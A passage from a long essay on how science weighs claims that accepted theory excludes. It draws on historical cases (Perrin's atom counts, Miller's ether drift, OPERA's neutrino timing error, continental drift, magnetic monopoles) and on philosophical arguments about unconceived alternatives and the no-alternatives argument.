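Doubting that atoms existed was more reasonable in the 1890s than it may now seem. Atoms explained why chemicals combine in fixed proportions and why gases expand when heated. But the theory that treated gases as swarms of molecules wrongly predicted how much heat it takes to warm oxygen, and physicists needed quantum mechanics to explain the error. Some chemists, notably Wilhelm Ostwald, thought they could do without atoms and explain everything in terms of energy.

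The test that changed Ostwald's mind came from tiny grains suspended in water, which jiggle constantly under a microscope. In 1905 Einstein worked out how far a grain should wander if water molecules are knocking it about. In a time t, its average squared displacement in one direction should be

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN)

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the water's viscosity, a the grain's radius and N the number of molecules in a mole. A grain a thousandth of a millimeter across should typically move about five thousandths of a millimeter in 30 seconds, which is easy to see. Experimenters could measure everything in the formula except N, so they could use it to count molecules.

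Starting in 1908, Jean Perrin and his students in Paris did this and got about 6.9 × 10²³. Perrin also measured how quickly the grains thinned out with height, as air does up a mountain, and got about 6.8 × 10²³. In his 1913 book *Les Atomes* he listed thirteen ways of finding N, using phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and the production of helium by radium. They all gave values between about 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

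If there were no molecules, there would be no reason for these thirteen methods to agree. If each could have given any figure across a tenfold range, the chance that twelve would all come within roughly 25% of the thirteenth would be about one in 350 million. The methods share some assumptions, so the true chance is higher, but their agreement still gives a very large Bayes factor for molecules. Ostwald wrote in 1909 that he was convinced, but historians disagree about whether Mach, who died in 1916, ever was.

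Mach was right to want a test, but his idea of what counted as one was too narrow. Physicists were able to count atoms in thirteen ways without seeing any. His objection applied equally to the ether, the invisible substance that most physicists of the 1890s thought filled space and carried light as air carries sound, so it couldn't show them that physicists would keep atoms and abandon the ether.

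### Dayton Miller's ether drift

If the earth moves through an ether at 30 kilometers per second, its speed around the sun, light should take slightly longer to make a round trip along the direction of motion than across it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the difference with an interferometer, which splits a beam of light in two, sends the halves along perpendicular arms, and recombines them into a pattern of stripes called fringes. As the device turns, an ether should make the fringes move back and forth twice per rotation. Michelson and Morley saw far less movement than they expected, and in 1905 Einstein's special relativity dispensed with the ether.

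The American physicist Dayton Miller kept looking, and in 1925 he announced that he had found a drift of about 10 kilometers per second on Mount Wilson in California. The fringe shift depends on the square of the speed. By the figures in *The classical ether-drift experiments* (2013), a speed of 30 kilometers per second should have produced a shift of 0.56 fringes in his apparatus, and he saw 0.044 on average, so

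speed = 30 × √(0.044/0.56) ≈ 8.4 kilometers per second

Einstein wrote that relativity would collapse if Miller was right. But in 1921, on hearing of an earlier positive result of Miller's, he had said, "Subtle is the Lord, but malicious he is not." Several groups repeated the experiment between 1926 and 1930, and none found Miller's effect. Most physicists concluded that Miller had made a mistake, although nobody could say what it was, just as nobody can yet explain DAMA's yearly cycle.

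In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues blamed temperature differences for Dayton Miller's result. Roberts, in *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result*, thinks they showed only a loose correlation and offers a fuller explanation. In the run Roberts examines most closely, the fringes drifted by about six fringe widths in 15 minutes, a hundred times the size of the effect Miller extracted. Miller subtracted this drift as if it were steady, but it départed from a steady drift by as much as half a fringe. He then averaged the turns in a way that removed every variation slower than two cycles per turn, the frequency he was looking for. Slow drifts are strongest at low frequencies, so the largest variation left was at that frequency, and he would probably have found a "signal" in almost any drifting instrument.

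After modeling the drift properly, Roberts gets a speed of zero, with an upper limit of 6 kilometers per second. The mathematics for this was not available to Miller, who died in 1941.

Roberts also says that physicists had accepted or rejected Miller's result mainly according to their prejudices. This is unfair to those who had repeated the experiment, who had a well-tested theory and several null results to go on. A few physicists still defend Miller. *The classical ether-drift experiments* accepts that temperature differences may have been involved but suggests that the earth's motion through a flow of energy in empty space caused them. Experiments with lasers have found that light travels at the same speed in every direction to about one part in 10¹⁷. In the old ether theory, Miller's drift would produce differences of about one part in a billion.

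### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011, physicists reported a result that was even harder to believe, that neutrinos had traveled faster than light. Their detector, OPERA, was at Gran Sasso, like DAMA, and recorded neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 kilometers away. About 15,000 neutrino events indicated that the particles were arriving 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would, so their speed exceeded light's by about 25 parts per million. The team had looked for an error for months. In CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, OPERA's spokesperson asked for independent measurements and declined to speculate about the physics.

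There was already some evidence against the result. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light-years away, and neutrinos from it reached the earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived four years early. But those neutrinos had only about a thousandth as much energy as OPERA's, so a defender of the result could say that only high-energy neutrinos travel that fast.

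Within days, Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, found a way to use OPERA's own neutrinos. They supposed that the speed was right and worked out what else would happen. A charged particle moving through water faster than light does in water gives off light and slows down. In the same way, they argued, a neutrino moving faster than light in empty space should give off pairs of electrons and positrons, losing about three quarters of its energy each time. If a neutrino set out from CERN with energy E₀, its energy E on arrival would be given roughly by

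1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/12.5⁵

with energies in billions of electron volts (GeV). One that started at 20 GeV would arrive with about 12.3, and one that started at 40 with about 12.5. Hardly any should arrive with more. But OPERA had detected plenty that did, including a group that averaged 43 GeV.

*Tests of Lorentz invariance* (2013) calls this the most convincing theoretical objection to the result, but notes that Cohen and Glashow didn't properly account for the length of the journey. Because neutrinos would lose energy in a few large steps, some could arrive without losing any. *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2011) calculates that a 19 GeV neutrino would travel about 490 kilometers on average before emitting a pair, so more than a fifth would complete the trip without emitting one. But this distance shrinks with the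 fifth power of the energy, so a 40 GeV neutrino would travel only about 12 kilometers on average.

Antonello and colleagues ran ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso in the same beam. If OPERA was right, their data should have contained more than seven million electron-positron pairs and almost no neutrino collisions that deposited more than 25 GeV each. They found no such pairs and 25 such collisions.

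A theory could escape the argument by changing other laws too. Brodsky and Gardner examined which theories the argument constrains in *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011). They pointed out that even if neutrinos couldn't emit pairs in empty space, they could still emit them in matter, and this beam travelled through rock all the way.

*Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) objects that a theoretical argument can't disprove an experiment and only another group's failure to repeat it can. This is too strict, because Cohen and Glashow hadn't relied only on the fact that relativity forbids faster-than-light travel. They had also derived a second prediction from the claim, which existing measurements contradicted. But they couldn't say what had gone wrong with the timing.

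The team repeated its own measurement in the fall of 2011 with much shorter pulses, and about 20 neutrinos again arrived early. The repeat ruled out one possible error, but it used the same clock. That winter the physicists found that the optical fiber carrying the time signal to the underground detector was not properly connected. Less light got through, so the electronics took longer to respond. This put the detector's clock about 73 nanoseconds behind and made every neutrino seem to arrive early. A second fault, in the clock's frequency, had partly hidden the first.

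The physicists worked out when the problem began from cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both OPERA and a neighboring detector. The time between the two signals jumped in August 2008 and jumped back when someone reconnected the fiber in December 2011. With both faults corrected, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, put the neutrinos 6.5 nanoseconds ahead of light, which was within the uncertainty of more than 7 nanoseconds. In May 2012 four experiments at Gran Sasso measured the speed again, and all four results were consistent with the speed of light. CERN's research director said this was "what we all expected deep down".

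### Continental drift

The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the lack of a mechanism can't have been the main reason geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's moving continents. In the usual account, they rejected the idea because Wegener couldn't say what moved the continents, which would make this a plain case of theory excluding something true. Jeffreys did show that Wegener's proposed forces were much too weak.

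Geologists had better mechanisms to choose from. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the underlying rock that carry the continents along, which is close to the modern view. Geologists also believed in other things they couldn't explain, such as ice ages. When nearly all of them accepted moving continents in the late 1960s, they still disagreed about what drove the movement.

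Oreskes points out that opposition to continental drift was strongest in the United States and attributes much of it to ideas about method. American geologists believed in collecting facts first and weighing several hypotheses against them. To them, Wegener seemed to have started with his answer and then looked for support. His theory also conflicted with a simplified model of the earth's crust that American surveyors had used with great success. Geologists elsewhere were often more open to drift, particularly those who had worked in the southern hemisphere and seen how well the rocks of Africa and South America matched.

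Their evidence was good but not decisive. Fossils of the same small freshwater reptile are found in Brazil and southern Africa, and it is unlikely to have swum the Atlantic. But American geologists proposed that narrow strips of land had once joined the continents and later sunk. They had little independent evidence for these land bridges, but as long as people found them believable, the fossils gave little reason to prefer drift. Wegener also offered a direct test, citing measurements in which Greenland seemed to be moving away from Europe by tens of meters a year. The real speed is about two centimeters a year, so his critics were right to distrust the figures.

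Much stronger evidence came from the ocean floor. Molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges and, as it hardens, records the direction of the earth's magnetic field, which reverses every so often. If the sea floor is spreading, each ridge should have matching magnetic stripes on either side. Ship surveys in the 1960s found these stripes, which land bridges couldn't explain.

The American geologists' mistake was less about physics than about how science should be done. They treated the way Wegener argued as evidence against continental drift. It was some evidence, since people who start from their conclusion are often mistaken, but it couldn't justify forty years of confidence that he was wrong.

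### Magnetic monopoles

Cutting a bar magnet in half produces two smaller magnets, each with a north and a south pole. Nobody has confirmed finding a magnetic monopole, which is a north or south pole by itself, but many theorists are sure that monopoles exist.

In 1931 Paul Dirac showed that quantum mechanics allows monopoles only if every electric charge e and magnetic charge g obey

eg = n/2

in physicists' natural units, where n is a whole number. So if a single monopole exists anywhere, electric charge has to come in multiples of a fixed amount. It does, and nobody has another generally accepted explanation. Then in 1974 Gerard 't Hooft and Alexander Polyakov independently found that theories uniting electromagnetism with the nuclear forces require monopoles. Joseph Polchinski, a string theorist, called their existence "one of the safest bets" about undiscovered physics in *Monopoles,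 Duality, and String Theory*. Dirac himself had lost confidence by then. *Magnetic Monopole Dynamics, Supersymmetry, and Duality* quotes him as writing that he was "inclined now to believe that monopoles do not exist".

A few experimenters thought they had found a magnetic monopole. On February 14, 1982, the current in a superconducting coil at Stanford jumped by exactly the amount a monopole would cause. Blas Cabrera had built the experiment and had been running it for 151 days. Mitsou (2026), in *Magnetic monopoles*, says a mechanical disturbance could also explain the jump. In 1985 a detector in London recorded another event, which remains unexplained. But that detector had about 400 times the exposure of Cabrera's, so if he had been seeing monopoles at a typical rate, the London group should have seen hundreds.

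Astronomy also counts against Cabrera's event. Monopoles would draw energy from the galaxy's magnetic field, and too many of them would have destroyed it. The resulting limit, called the Parker bound, allows about one monopole a year through every 1,000 square meters. Even at that rate, Cabrera's five-centimeter coil would have had only about one chance in 600,000 of catching one, so it is much more plausible that something disturbed the equipment.

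The latest searches have found no monopoles. In August 2026, *Timing-Based Search for Magnetic Monopoles with the NOvA Detector on the Surface* (2026) reported none in 2,743 days of data from a 14,000-ton detector, which puts the limit on their flux slightly below the Parker bound. In October, Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Ultra-Relativistic Magnetic Monopoles with LHAASO-KM2A*, looked for monopoles moving extremely close to the speed of light, using a detector array high in the mountains of China. They found none in 1,439 days. For the fastest monopoles in their search, this sets a limit of about one a year per square kilometer, which is over a thousand times stricter than Parker's.

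Searches at the Large Hadron Collider have excluded some kinds of monopole with masses up to about 4,000 GeV. Unified theories predict monopoles with masses of around 10¹⁵ GeV, hundreds of billions of times more. These would also probably move too slowly for the LHAASO search to detect. The best general limit on slow monopoles is about a seventh of the Parker bound and comes from the MACRO experiment, which ended in 2000.

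Theorists have a reason to expect these searches to fail. By early calculations, the young universe should have produced so many monopoles that they would outweigh everything else in it. This problem helped lead to the theory of inflation, in which the universe briefly expanded so fast that it spread the monopoles extremely thin. Physicists have other reasons to believe in inflation, so they didn't invent it just to save monopoles. But if inflation left hardly any within reach, physicists would find nothing whether or not monopoles exist, and the Bayes factor of another null result is practically 1. The null results are strong evidence against common monopoles but almost no evidence against rare ones, much as the failures to confirm Weber's signals were no evidence against weaker gravitational waves.

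Polchinski recognized that this is awkward, since theory predicts something and also suggests that nobody may ever see it. The prediction he called a safe bet may never be confirmed, and it depends on unified theories that have no direct experimental confirmation either.

### Why these cases give no success rate

| Claim | Theory at the time | Tests at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune exists | Newton's law seemed to require it | Galle's search | Found in 1846 |
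| Vulcan exists | Newton's law seemed to require it | Unreliable sightings, then failed searches | Doesn't exist |
| Neutrinos exist | Energy conservation seemed to require them, but detection looked impossible | Missing energy, then recoiling nuclei | Detected in 1956 |
| Atoms exist | Explained much of chemistry, with some failures | Only indirect evidence until Perrin | Exist |
| The earth drifts through an ether | Relativity excluded it | Miller found a drift and others didn't | Flawed analysis of a drifting instrument |
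| Neutrinos outran light | Relativity excluded it | OPERA found it twice | Badly connected fiber |
| Continents move | No agreed mechanism | Matching fossils and rocks | They move |
| Magnetic monopoles exist | Unified theories require them | No confirmed detection | Unknown |

How often theory was right about unobserved entities depends on how we count. Theorists were right that the neutrino existed but wrong that no one could detect it, so the case could count as a success or a failure. Vulcan could count as a failure for Newton's law or as a success for the astronomers who gave up on the planet before 1915.

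Even with an agreed way of counting, the cases are a poor sample because people remember the dramatic ones. Suppose that scientists dismiss 10,000 claims on theoretical grounds and that 100 of these are true. Historians cover half of the true ones, because a vindicated outcast makes a good story, but only one in a thousand of the false ones, or about ten. In those 60 histories the scientists are wrong five times out of six, although they were right in 99% of all their dismissals.

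The record may also overstate how reliable theory is. Because of the hot stove effect, true claims that scientists dismissed and nobody tested don't appear in the histories either. Anyone who argues from the history of science, as the philosopher Kyle Stanford does from past theories, has to consider both kinds of missing case.

A better estimate would start from a complete list of claims compiled before anyone knew which were true. The Paris Academy had such a list in its seventy years of submissions on squaring the circle, and Lindemann later proved that all of them were wrong. But that subject was unusually easy to judge. A more useful study would take every proposal that a funding agency rejected as implausible in a single year, such as 1990, and find out what became of each idea. Even then, researchers could count a rejected idea as true only if somebody else had later tested it.

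## Whether scientists can know that no unknown theory would allow the claim

When scientists reject a claim because accepted theory forbids it, they assume that no better, unknown theory would allow it. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the sun had almost certainly not lit the earth for as long as 500 million years, because nothing he knew of could have kept it hot that long. The sun is about 4.6 billion years old, and it runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had imagined in 1862.

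Thomson was right that the sun can't make energy from nothing, but he mistakenly treated his list of heat sources as complete. He partly saw the risk, writing that people couldn't go on enjoying the sun's heat for many million years more unless there were "sources now unknown to us".

### Stanford's argument from the history of science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks scientists are usually in Thomson's position. He first argued this in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) and summarizes the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

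Philosophers had long worried that the same evidence can fit more than one theory. Stanford is concerned with unconceived alternatives that working scientists would take seriously if they knew of them. Many earlier examples were far-fetched, such as an evil demon who makes everything look exactly as physics predicts. Stanford sets the demon aside because it would cast doubt on every belief, not just scientific ones.

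Stanford's evidence that there are unknown theories today that fit the evidence is that there have been so often before. Physicists went from Aristotle's account of motion to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to relativity and quantum mechanics. Much of the evidence for each theory supported its successors just as well, but physicists couldn't take this into account because nobody had thought of those successors yet. The same happened with heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sends out tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never thought of the later idea that parents and children are alike because they grow from the same inherited material.

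Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, though he admits that history can't prove it. An older argument is that since many successful theories turned out to be false, ours probably will as well. People can answer that ours have passed far more tests. That answer is weaker against Stanford, because his argument concerns the limits of scientists' imaginations, and it is hard to show that physicists today are more imaginative than Newton was.

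### Replies to Stanford

The philosopher Philip Kitcher replied to worries of this kind with "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". This is good advice about what to work on, since nobody can test an unstated theory. But Thomson was wrong by a factor of nine or more, even though his critics couldn't have given him a rival explanation.

Other critics point out that Darwin's failure to think of something doesn't mean biologists as a group would have missed it. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) finds two replies to this criticism inadequate. He also argues that Stanford hasn't given evidence that currently accepted theories have unconceived alternatives.

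Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, thinks that a good answer to the older argument would also answer Stanford. People can limit their belief to the parts of a theory that they have good reason to expect its successors to keep.

Only a theory's predictions matter for theoretical exclusion. The philosopher of physics Richard Dawid calls a theory viable in a given range if its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect there. Newton's mechanics is viable for cannonballs, although it is false. If a theory is viable for the conditions a claim is about, and it rules out the claim, then the claim is false, even if physicists later replace the theory. Carroll relies on this when he limits his conclusions to everyday conditions. Stanford can accept it too, because he is willing to use theories for prediction without believing their descriptions of things nobody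 can observe.

This seems to be the best reply, but it justifies ruling out a claim only within the range where people have tested the theory. In 1862 physicists knew a great deal about furnaces but almost nothing about matter at the temperature and pressure of the sun's core. Someone also has to judge whether a new claim falls within the tested range, and an unknown theory might draw the boundaries of that range differently.

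### When a very improbable theory can't be ignored

When the prior probabilities of the theories they know add up to nearly 1, Bayesians often ignore any others. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows that this can lead to serious errors.

In their example, someone flips a fair coin to decide how to fill an urn with 10¹⁵ balls. If the first head comes on the first flip, all the balls but one are labeled A, and the last is labeled Z. If it comes on the second flip, all but one are labeled B, and the last is labeled Z. The pattern continues through the alphabet, and if the first head comes on the 26th flip, all the balls are labeled Z. If there are no heads in 26 flips, the person starts again. You draw one ball at random, and it is a Z.

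| How the urn was filled | Probability before the draw | Chance of drawing a Z | Probability after, leaving out "all Z" | Probability after, with every theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all A | 50% | 10⁻¹⁵ | 50% | 0.000003% |
| Nearly all B | 25% | 10⁻¹⁵ | 25% | 0.000002% |
| Nearly all C, D, … or Y | 25% | 10⁻¹⁵ | 25% | 0.000002% |
| All Z | 0.0000015% | 1 | – | 99.99999% |

Leaving out a theory can mislead you even if its prior is about one in 67 million. After you draw a Z, the omitted theory is almost certainly true, because every other theory makes a Z almost impossible. Without it, the draw wouldn't change your opinion about the other theories at all.

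Fitelson and Thomason also imagine that every photograph from space had shown an earth with four corners. The idea that the earth is a tetrahedron is so implausible that nobody had mentioned it, even to dismiss it. If the tetrahedron theory started with a probability of one in ten million, then after the photographs the probability that the earth is a sphere should fall from 99.9999% to about 0.1%. People who considered only the theories they had heard of would remain almost certain that the earth is a sphere.

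They conclude that people can safely ignore improbable theories if at least one explanation under consideration makes the evidence reasonably probable. Otherwise, people would have to know that none of the ignored theories makes the evidence reasonably probable, and nobody can know this about theories that nobody has thought of.

When a single experiment conflicts with a well-tested theory, a mistake by the experimenters could usually explain the result without a new theory. Deception explained Mrs. Stewart's scores as well as telepathy did, so Jaynes didn't need to rule out undiscovered physics.

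The possibility of an unknown theory matters more as mistakes become less likely. Suppose physicists think there is one chance in a million that their theory is wrong and that the correct, unknown theory guarantees an effect theirs forbids. If one laboratory reports the effect, and there is a 1% chance that a mistake would produce the report, the odds in favor of the unknown theory are only 1 to 10,000. If many laboratories using different methods report it, and the chance that mistakes would produce all the reports is only one in a billion, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in its favor. Physicists who considered only the accepted theory would still attribute the reports to mistakes.

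This calculation depends on what unstated theories would predict, which nobody can say. If only one in 10,000 of the theories that might replace the accepted one would produce this effect, the odds are back to 10 to 1 in favor of mistakes.

### The no-alternatives argument

Physicists sometimes trust a theory partly because a long search for alternatives has failed. Before the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, most particle physicists already expected it, because they knew of no other good way to make their theory work. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search can make a theory more probable even when nobody has tested its new predictions. For a theory H, they use four variables:

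- T: whether H agrees with all past and future observations
- F: whether scientists have failed to find an alternative to H, despite trying hard
- Y: the number of alternatives, including those nobody has thought of
- D: how hard it is to find one, given scientists' abilities and equipment

An alternative has to fit the existing data and the field's theoretical requirements, and predict something different for future experiments. Changing a number in H doesn't make a new theory.

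They assume that F bears on T only through Y. If we somehow knew that H had exactly three alternatives, we wouldn't change our opinion of H on hearing that nobody had found them. They also assume that the difficulty of the search doesn't depend on how many alternatives there are. A harder search is at least as likely to fail, and extra alternatives never make it more likely to fail or make H more likely to be right. Finally, there must be at least two possible values of Y for which the larger number makes both a failed search and H's success less likely. Given all this,

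P(T | F) > P(T)

When there are few alternatives to H, a search for them is more likely to fail, and H is more likely to be right. Learning that the search has failed therefore makes it more probable that there are few alternatives, and so more probable that H is right. This holds even for people who suspect that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

How much more probable H becomes depends on how good the search was. Suppose H has either no alternatives or ten, with equal probability. Its chance of being right is 90% if it has none and 9% if it has ten.

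| Chance that scientists would find any given alternative | Probability of H before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 82% |
| 1% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally likely to be 20% or 1% | 50% | 63% |

In the last row, the probability that the search is the hard kind also rises from 50% to 63%. Dawid and colleagues admit that a failed search can support the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for scientists at least as strongly as it supports the theory.

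The starting probabilities also matter. If scientists initially saw only a 1% chance that H has no alternatives, even the better search would raise H's probability only from 10% to 16%. The philosopher Tushar Menon has objected that the argument gives substantial support only if the starting probabilities are implausibly fine-tuned. Dawid, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that the necessary starting probabilities are reasonable in a field that has been successful.

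### Why Dawid combines three arguments

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, agrees that a failed search isn't enough by itself. He combines it with the record of similar theories and with unexpected explanations, in which a theory turns out to solve problems it wasn't developed to solve. He thinks all three are evidence that few alternatives exist.

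The record helps to show why a search failed. If scientists had been too limited to find the many alternatives to their theories, those theories would have kept passing new tests only by great luck. In the example, a theory passes its tests 90% of the time if it has no alternatives and 9% of the time if it has ten. If all the theories in a field are alike in this respect, each success makes the odds that they have no alternatives ten times higher. Two successes would raise a 1% chance to about even odds, the starting point in the table.

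But the record of past theories is useful only if the new theory resembles them. Failed searches for alternatives help show which past theories to compare it with, the ones that also seemed to have no alternatives. If a theory unexpectedly solves other problems, that is evidence that it has few alternatives, because when a field has many problems and only a few possible theories, each theory has to solve several. This evidence can mislead, since the problems may be connected for reasons unrelated to the theory.

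Dawid developed these arguments partly to explain why many physicists trust string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and which nobody has been able to test. He claims only that the arguments can raise a theory's probability substantially. He says no field has ever confirmed a theory conclusively this way, and he doesn't expect physics to do so.

### Oriti's objections

The physicist Daniele Oriti works on quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. String theory is one of several candidates. In *No alternative to proliferation*, Oriti (2017) says it is never true that scientists have only one explanation. When they say there is no alternative, they usually mean that the others are less developed or don't meet some requirement they have chosen. A theory can be less developed because fewer people have worked on it. Oriti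 thinks that saying "no alternative" only restates earlier judgments, and that researchers should examine the reasons for those judgments instead.

He also worries that if physicists trust a theory more because it has no rivals, they will put less effort into looking for rivals, and the theory will continue to have none. This is another example of the hot stove effect. Stanford's history adds to Oriti's doubts, and Oriti thinks modern scientific institutions make researchers more cautious about new theories than they used to be.

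Oriti asks for the success rate of similar theories rather than a collection of their successes. In the example, one failed theory would divide the odds that there are no alternatives by about nine, nearly canceling the effect of one success.

Oriti recommends developing as many rival theories as possible, especially when experiments are scarce. This would also strengthen the no-alternatives argument when it applies. In the table, a failed search adds a lot only if the scientists had a good chance of finding an alternative, and they have little chance if nobody pays them to look. So Oriti may go too far in denying the argument any value. If physicists agreed in advance on what a good theory must do, and well-funded skeptics then searched for twenty years without finding another theory that did it, their failure would be real evidence.

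### Cosmic inflation

Inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast, is a good test of Dawid's approach. In *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, Wolf (2023) thinks inflation does very well on unexpected explanations. Physicists came to it from particle physics, then found that it explains why space is nearly flat and why the radiation left over from the early universe has almost the same temperature in every direction, to about one part in 100,000. It also explains the slight unevenness in matter that grew into galaxies.

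Wolf thinks it is too early to say that inflation has no alternatives. Some physicists are developing theories in which the universe contracted before it began to expand, and these can also explain its flatness and even temperature, though often with extra complications. Inflation isn't really a single theory either, since one survey counted 74 versions of its simplest form.

He also doubts that the record of similar theories supports inflation. Physicists were right to expect the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, but their theory of particles didn't work without something like the Higgs, and gravitational waves follow directly from general relativity. Inflation is different because the older big bang theory is consistent without it, though that theory has to assume that the universe started out very flat and even, which many physicists find unsatisfying. Dawid and the philosopher Casey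 McCoy think the success of particle physics and general relativity does lend inflation some support.

Wolf concludes that inflation's explanations are a good reason to pursue it but not yet strong support for believing it. If astronomers detected gravitational waves from the early universe with the right properties, the older theory could no longer explain the observations on its own, and the case for inflation would be much stronger.

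### Turning the argument against a claim

Dawid and his colleagues use failed searches to support theories. Using one to reject a claim that a theory forbids is an inference from their work and Stanford's, and not something they argue for themselves. It rests on a simple formula. If H forbids the claim, then

probability of the claim = P(H is wrong in these conditions) × P(the right theory allows the claim, if H is wrong)

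In the first row of the table, the failed search lowers the probability that H is wrong from about 50% to 18%. If one in 100 of the possible replacements would allow the claim, the claim's probability falls from about 0.5% to 0.18%. So a failed search for alternatives can count against a claim that nobody has tested.

But this is weak evidence. Even that fairly good search cuts the claim's probability less than threefold, while one failed replication with 80% power would cut its odds nearly fivefold. In the second row, where alternatives are hard to find, the claim's probability hardly changes.

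The other part of the formula is often more important. An unknown theory undermines an exclusion only if it allows the claim. Since 1775 physicists have replaced most of the theories that the Paris academicians relied on, but perpetual motion machines are impossible under the new ones too. Even if Stanford is right that today's theories have unknown rivals, such machines are still very improbable.

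It also matters whether people have looked for a theory that would allow the claim. Few physicists have looked for one that fits all the existing measurements and allows psi, so the lack of a good one is weak evidence that none is possible. More theorists have tried to explain how cold fusion could produce heat without the usual radiation, so their failure to find an explanation that most physicists accept is stronger evidence. In 2011, theorists quickly proposed ways for neutrinos to outrun light, so a no-alternatives argument against the claim that they did would have been weak, even though the claim was false.

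A field's history can strengthen or weaken this kind of rejection. As with unobserved entities, the best evidence would be a complete list of past exclusions and the results of later tests. The list would count for more if the tests covered conditions like the new claim's, and if people who would have gained by overturning the theory had tried to. It would count for less if researchers had often abandoned theories even for conditions they had already studied closely, or if they had all learned the same ideas and had little to gain by questioning them.

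Even a perfect record can't rule out error, just as a drug trial with no strokes can't show that the risk of stroke is zero. To reach Carroll's one in a billion from the record alone, physicists would need about three billion successful tests of separate exclusions. They have to justify a probability that low mostly from the physics of the particular claim, such as how much force it takes to bend a spoon.
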